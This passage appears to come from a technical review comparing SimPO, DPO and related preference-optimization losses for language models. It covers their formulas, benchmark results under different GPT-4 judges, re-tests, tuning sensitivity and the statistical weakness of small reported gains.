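Both versions end with evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. GPT-4-Preview-1106, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers on all three, and the older GPT-4 also judged those on MT-Bench. A method that happens to suit GPT-4-Preview-1106 can therefore score higher on all three.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences. They left out PPO, the best-performing method in AlpacaFarm's human evaluation, because other researchers had already compared it with DPO.

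### How SimPO's loss differs from DPO's

DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a frozen reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \operatorname{average}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}
$$

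Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. The other symbols mean the same as in DPO's loss.

Meng and colleagues argue that DPO's training objective does not match how the model generates text. DPO scores a response by its probability relative to a reference model, but the trained model generates from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains this average directly, which also saves the memory a reference model would need.

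Averaging the log-probability over tokens matters because a long answer nearly always has a lower total probability than a short one. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, while the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected answer is far more likely overall, but the preferred answer has the higher average per token, −0.8 against −1.0. Meng and colleagues found that without this averaging, the model learned to write longer and worse answers.

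With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is about 1.04. The model already ranks the two answers correctly, but the expression is positive only when the gap between the averages exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 here. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, which puts $\gamma/\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.75.

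### The gains reported in 2024

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO on Mistral 7B by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

| Starting point | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 8.4% | 1.3% | 6.3 |
| Base | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 7.3 |
| Base | SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 7.3 |
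| Instruct | No further training | 17.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 7.6 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% | 7.6 |

MT-Bench shows no difference between DPO and SimPO in either case. CPO, which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss, scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard when training started from the instruct model, slightly higher than SimPO.

Human votes also provide some evidence. Meng and colleagues' strongest model, Gemma-2-9B-it trained further with SimPO, ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. Voters apparently preferred the SimPO-trained model, but this compares SimPO with no further training, so it doesn't show that DPO would have done worse on the same data.

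### The released models under GPT-4.1

In October 2026, Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the Llama 3 8B models that Meng and colleagues had released from their base setup, and plain SFT ranked first. The table gives the individual scores and the results of a second test on the hard prompts from the newer version of Arena-Hard, which has a stronger baseline model. For comparison, it also gives the 2024 scores of Mistral 7B models trained with the same recipe.

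| Method | Mistral 7B, judged by GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Llama 3 8B, judged by GPT-4.1 (2026) | Llama 3 8B on Arena-Hard v2.0, judged by GPT-4.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.3% | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 6.9% | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 16.6% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 10.4% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 8.0% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 7.5% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 7.0% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 5.6% | 10.3% | 0.7% |
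| SLiC-HF | 7.3% | 7.7% | 0.5% |

The Llama 3 SFT model scored about eight times higher in the new test than in Meng and colleagues' own Arena-Hard test, where it scored 3.3%. Sampling error can't explain its lead over SimPO in the new test, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. They run from 24.5% to 28.1% for SFT and from 18.4% to 22.2% for SimPO.

On the original Arena-Hard prompts, SimPO still beat DPO by 3.8 points, and their intervals don't overlap. SimPO, DPO, R-DPO, IPO, ORPO and KTO also kept the same relative order as in the Mistral results, although the base models differ. Qu and colleagues describe the new order as substantially different from earlier reports, which is certainly true of the positions of SFT and CPO. So the re-test mostly undermines the claim that these methods improved on SFT, and gives less reason to doubt SimPO's lead over DPO.

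It isn't clear from the published evidence which of several possible causes is right. The most obvious is that GPT-4.1, as the judge, may give lower scores for something that preference optimization adds to answers and that GPT-4 Turbo scored highly. But *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to judge Arena-Hard answers from versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and every preference optimization method it tested scored higher than the untouched model. A newer OpenAI judge therefore doesn't always give lower scores after this kind of training, although that study used a different judge and starting model.

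The SFT model's 26.4% is also suspiciously high. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much more thoroughly trained assistant, scored 22.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 23.6% with GPT-4.1-mini. It would be odd if a model fine-tuned only on UltraChat were really better. These scores make explanations based only on the judge less convincing, but changing the judge can shift scores in unexpected ways.

The answers themselves may have changed. Qu and colleagues name the judges but don't describe the settings they used to generate these answers. A lower length limit would cut off answers from models that write more, and a different sampling temperature could make some models' answers ramble. The chat template could also matter, since Feuer and colleagues nearly halved one model's LiveBench average by using the wrong one. But a template could explain the reversal only if it hurt the preference-trained models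 much more than the SFT model. Arena-Hard's style control, if it was on, would also have lowered the scores of models with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

Damaged model files are a less likely explanation, because Qu and colleagues ran the released SimPO models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and got results very similar to those of their own models.

If the 2024 answers still exist, GPT-4.1 could judge them directly. If SFT won again, the judge would be the cause. If it lost, the cause would have to be how the new answers were produced or scored.

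### When a company retires the judge

Nobody can repeat the original test exactly, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4-Preview-1106. Qu and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving Arena-Hard out of their main results.

The same problem affects AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses the same judge by default. Meng and colleagues state that they used that judge for both benchmarks. Qu and colleagues report new AlpacaEval 2.0 scores but don't name the judge, saying only that they followed the official settings. They may have run the benchmark before the judge was retired or used a substitute. This uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons within their paper, since every method went through the same pipeline, but it makes comparisons with scores from 2024 unreliable.

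Researchers can reduce the damage by publishing the answers as well as the scores, so that others can judge the answers again. They can also add a second judge with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw.

### Later tests of SimPO against DPO

Several later papers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a variant of SimPO, and *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a variant of DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

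| Study | Judge | No further training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.0% | 40.2% | 43.8% |
| Tang and Feng | GPT-4.1-mini | 24.8% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.5% | 46.4% | not tested |

The scores without further training range from 24.0% to 28.5%, even though they all come from the same public model. Differences in training cannot explain this 4.5-point spread, which presumably comes from the generation settings, the exact version of the judge and chance. The spread is larger than many published gains, so researchers should never compare a new method's score with an older method's score from another paper.

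SimPO leads DPO by 2.9 to 4.4 points in each of the three papers that tested both methods. This gives some support to Meng and colleagues, but the papers may have reused released models, in which case they are not independent replications. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO, and their best version gained 17.9 points over the starting model. SimPO gained 18.7 to 19.8 points in the other papers, so careful tuning may have closed most of the gap.

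Which method wins can also depend on the test, even with the same judge. These are Tang and Feng's results for the two methods.

| Test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 40.2% | 38.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 33.5% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback prompts | 62.4% | 50.2% |

On the held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the judge compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and DPO's win rate was 12 points higher than SimPO's. SimPO had the higher length-controlled score, so a paper that reported only one of the two results would recommend a different method depending on which it chose. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement, because the UltraFeedback comparison doesn't correct for it. On Gemma-2-9B-it, however, DPO led even on the length-controlled score, by 58.0% to 54.1%.

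Tang and Feng report standard errors of about 1.6 points for the raw win rates but only about 0.3 for the length-controlled ones, although both come from the same 805 judgments. The smaller figure probably measures how much the regression's predictions vary between prompts and leaves out the uncertainty of the regression itself. Taken literally, it would make the evidence for SimPO's 2.9-point lead look overwhelming.

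In Qu and colleagues' own training runs, SimPO and DPO performed about the same. SimPO scored 19.7% against DPO's 19.2% on Llama 3 8B, and 16.8% against 17.2% on Qwen3 8B. The standard errors are typically 1.0 to 1.2 points, so both differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

Methods with similar judged scores can produce very different models. R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO's loss, scored 19.5% on Llama 3 8B in these tests, about the same as DPO. But it solved only 39.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% for DPO and 49.2% for the SFT model. R-DPO caused no such drop on Qwen3 8B. Anyone who looked only at the win rate would miss the drop on Llama, as they would miss DPO's loss of knowledge on SOS-Bench.

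### The effect of tuning

When Qu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.10, DPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 19.2% to 8.7%. In their main comparison, the six strongest existing methods, including DPO and SimPO, differed by only 3.1 points.

SimPO has two coefficients to set, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and Fan and colleagues show that a poor choice can sharply lower the win rate. They trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, with $\beta = 2$ on pairs whose two answers were similar in quality. Its win rate was 3.2% with $\gamma = 6$, 46.9% with $\gamma = 3$, and 49.5% with $\gamma = 1$. On pairs with a large difference in quality, the win rate barely changed, at 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2% for the same three values of $\gamma$.

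Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect of $\gamma$ depends on the data. That may be true, but they used $\beta = 2$ for the first set of pairs and $\beta = 10$ for the second. With $\gamma = 6$, SimPO's target gap between the average log-probabilities is 3 for the first set and only 0.6 for the second. To reach a gap of 3, the preferred answer's typical token must be about 20 times as likely as the rejected answer's. The difference in $\beta$ alone could explain much of the result.

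New methods also have settings, and researchers often choose them based on benchmark scores. Qu and colleagues' LSC-DPO is designed to keep the training signal near a target level. Their preliminary tests on other data had suggested targets between 0.35 and 0.45. On Qwen3 8B, the three values they tried in this range gave AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of 22.1%, 18.9% and 18.6%. The paper's main results use the highest-scoring value, which beats DPO by 4.9 points, while either of the others would have beaten it by less than 2.

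### Twenty variants with five seeds each

Li, whose comparison of methods at several model sizes appeared in the first section, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times with different random seeds. Li tested the models on GSM8K, so no judge was involved.

If the 19 comparisons with DPO were independent and no variant were better or worse than DPO, the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false finding 62% of the time. Li therefore used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and lowers it to about 0.26%.

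| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant significantly beat DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is mostly wasted effort and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

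This conclusion is too strong. The experiment could easily have missed real gains, so ORPO and DPOP may well be better than DPO on this task. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If a variant's runs varied as much, it would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. A true advantage of 4 points, which most researchers would welcome, would pass only about one time in six. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point, but five runs per method are far too few for that.

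SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li says each variant used its published defaults, but lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, far from the values Meng and colleagues recommend. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is 5, so the loss's target margin is met only when the preferred answer's typical token is about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Fan and colleagues' model collapsed at a ratio of only 3. The settings can't fully explain the result, though, because SimPO came first on Li's 7-billion-parameter model with the same listed values.

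That first place depends on how strictly the program marks the answers. Strict marking requires the expected answer format, while flexible marking also accepts other formats. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Strict marking | Flexible marking |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

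Under flexible marking, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. SFT still falls from first to last as the model grows, but SimPO rises from last to first only under strict marking. These figures fit Li's suggestion that the larger models differ mostly in how reliably they follow the format.

In the same study, DPO at first scored exactly 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters with each of three seeds. Li found that the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data had ignored the chosen seed and used its default every time, so the three runs were identical. After the fix, DPO's scores fell to 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, while SimPO's ranged from 36.9% to 41.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs differed by 4 points. A paper with the same fault would report almost no variation between runs, making its results look unusually reliable.

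The 100 runs may also have this fault. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods each ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, yet accuracy varied across seeds for all 20. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the reported variation may differ from that of five independent runs.

Li's study is also limited because Li worked alone, used one model family, and built the preference pairs from the models' own solutions to mathematics problems. The results are a reason to doubt small gains from new losses, but they can't show which method produces the most helpful answers.

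### Comparisons that tune every method

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared the losses on instruction following. They tuned every method to a similar extent, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each in every main experiment. They trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with further experiments on summarization and mathematics. Choosing among so many versions by benchmark score inflates the results, but in much the same way for every method.

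Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ parameter to ORPO and a related one-stage method called ASFT, which normally have no $\beta$. Both methods improved, so part of the gap between them and DPO had come from the training procedure. The SFT stage could be small, since 5 to 10% of UltraChat was enough for most methods to reach at least 95% of their full-data score.

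After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The most important difference was between *pairwise* and *pointwise* losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's or SimPO's, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss, such as ASFT's, separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

Suppose a model scores the preferred answer 3 and the rejected one 1. With $\beta = 1$, the pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3-1)$, or 0.13, and it would be the same if the scores were 1 and −1. The pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$, would fall from 1.36 to 0.63, although the model separates the answers equally well in both cases. Some prompts may raise the scores of all their answers, and part of the training with a pointwise loss goes toward removing that shared effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues found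 evidence that such prompt-specific effects explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods, which appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

Li found no advantage for pairwise methods over pointwise ones. Of two pointwise methods, Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above DPO and APO scored 1.7 points below it. Neither difference was significant, and the experiment had so little statistical power that it is only weak evidence against a pairwise advantage.

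Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect a large difference between SimPO and DPO once both are well tuned, because both are pairwise. SimPO's gains in the 2024 results may have come as much from luck or unequal tuning as from its loss, even though Meng and colleagues stressed that every method needs tuning.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) varied the tasks, rewards and training settings. According to Li, it compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but used only one model size, so it could not have shown whether the ranking changes with size. Li also cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues that separated the effects of the preference data, training procedure and loss for DPO and PPO. Changing one of these at a time is the right approach, because a paper that introduces a new loss often changes the data as well. However, that study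 covered too few algorithms to rank DPO's variants.

### Reporting a small difference

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues set a good example in how they report their new method, AdaDPO. It changes DPO's loss so that training raises the probability of the preferred answer as strongly as it lowers that of the rejected one. They ran AdaDPO and DPO with the same 16 combinations of settings and published how often each method won as well as the best scores.

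| Test | DPO, best version | AdaDPO, best version | Combinations won by AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 46.4% | 48.3% | 13 of 16 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 44.5% | 46.1% | 9 of 16 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% | not stated |
| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 | not stated |

On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals run from 41.1% to 44.6% for DPO and from 39.7% to 43.1% for AdaDPO. These intervals overlap so much that the researchers report no significant difference. They also decline to interpret their method's 0.02-point lead on MT-Bench. A paired analysis would be more sensitive, but the 1.4-point gap on Arena-Hard would probably still not be significant.

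They are less cautious about AlpacaEval 2.0, saying that AdaDPO consistently outperforms DPO. AdaDPO's best length-controlled score is 1.9 points higher than DPO's, and the only standard error they give for each method is 1.8. AdaDPO's length-controlled wins in 13 of 16 combinations are better evidence than the two best scores. If the combinations were independent and the methods equally good, AdaDPO would win at least 13 about 1% of the time. But all 16 use the same prompts, starting model and training data, so a peculiarity of any of these could produce most of the wins. On raw win rate, AdaDPO wins 9 of 16, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

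These published details show that AdaDPO may be slightly better than DPO on one measure and about equal on the others. Fan and colleagues' method leads its closest rival, AlphaDPO, by 0.5 points with one version of the Llama 3 training data and trails it by 1.2 with another. Their main table has no standard errors, so readers can't tell from it whether either difference is larger than chance would produce.
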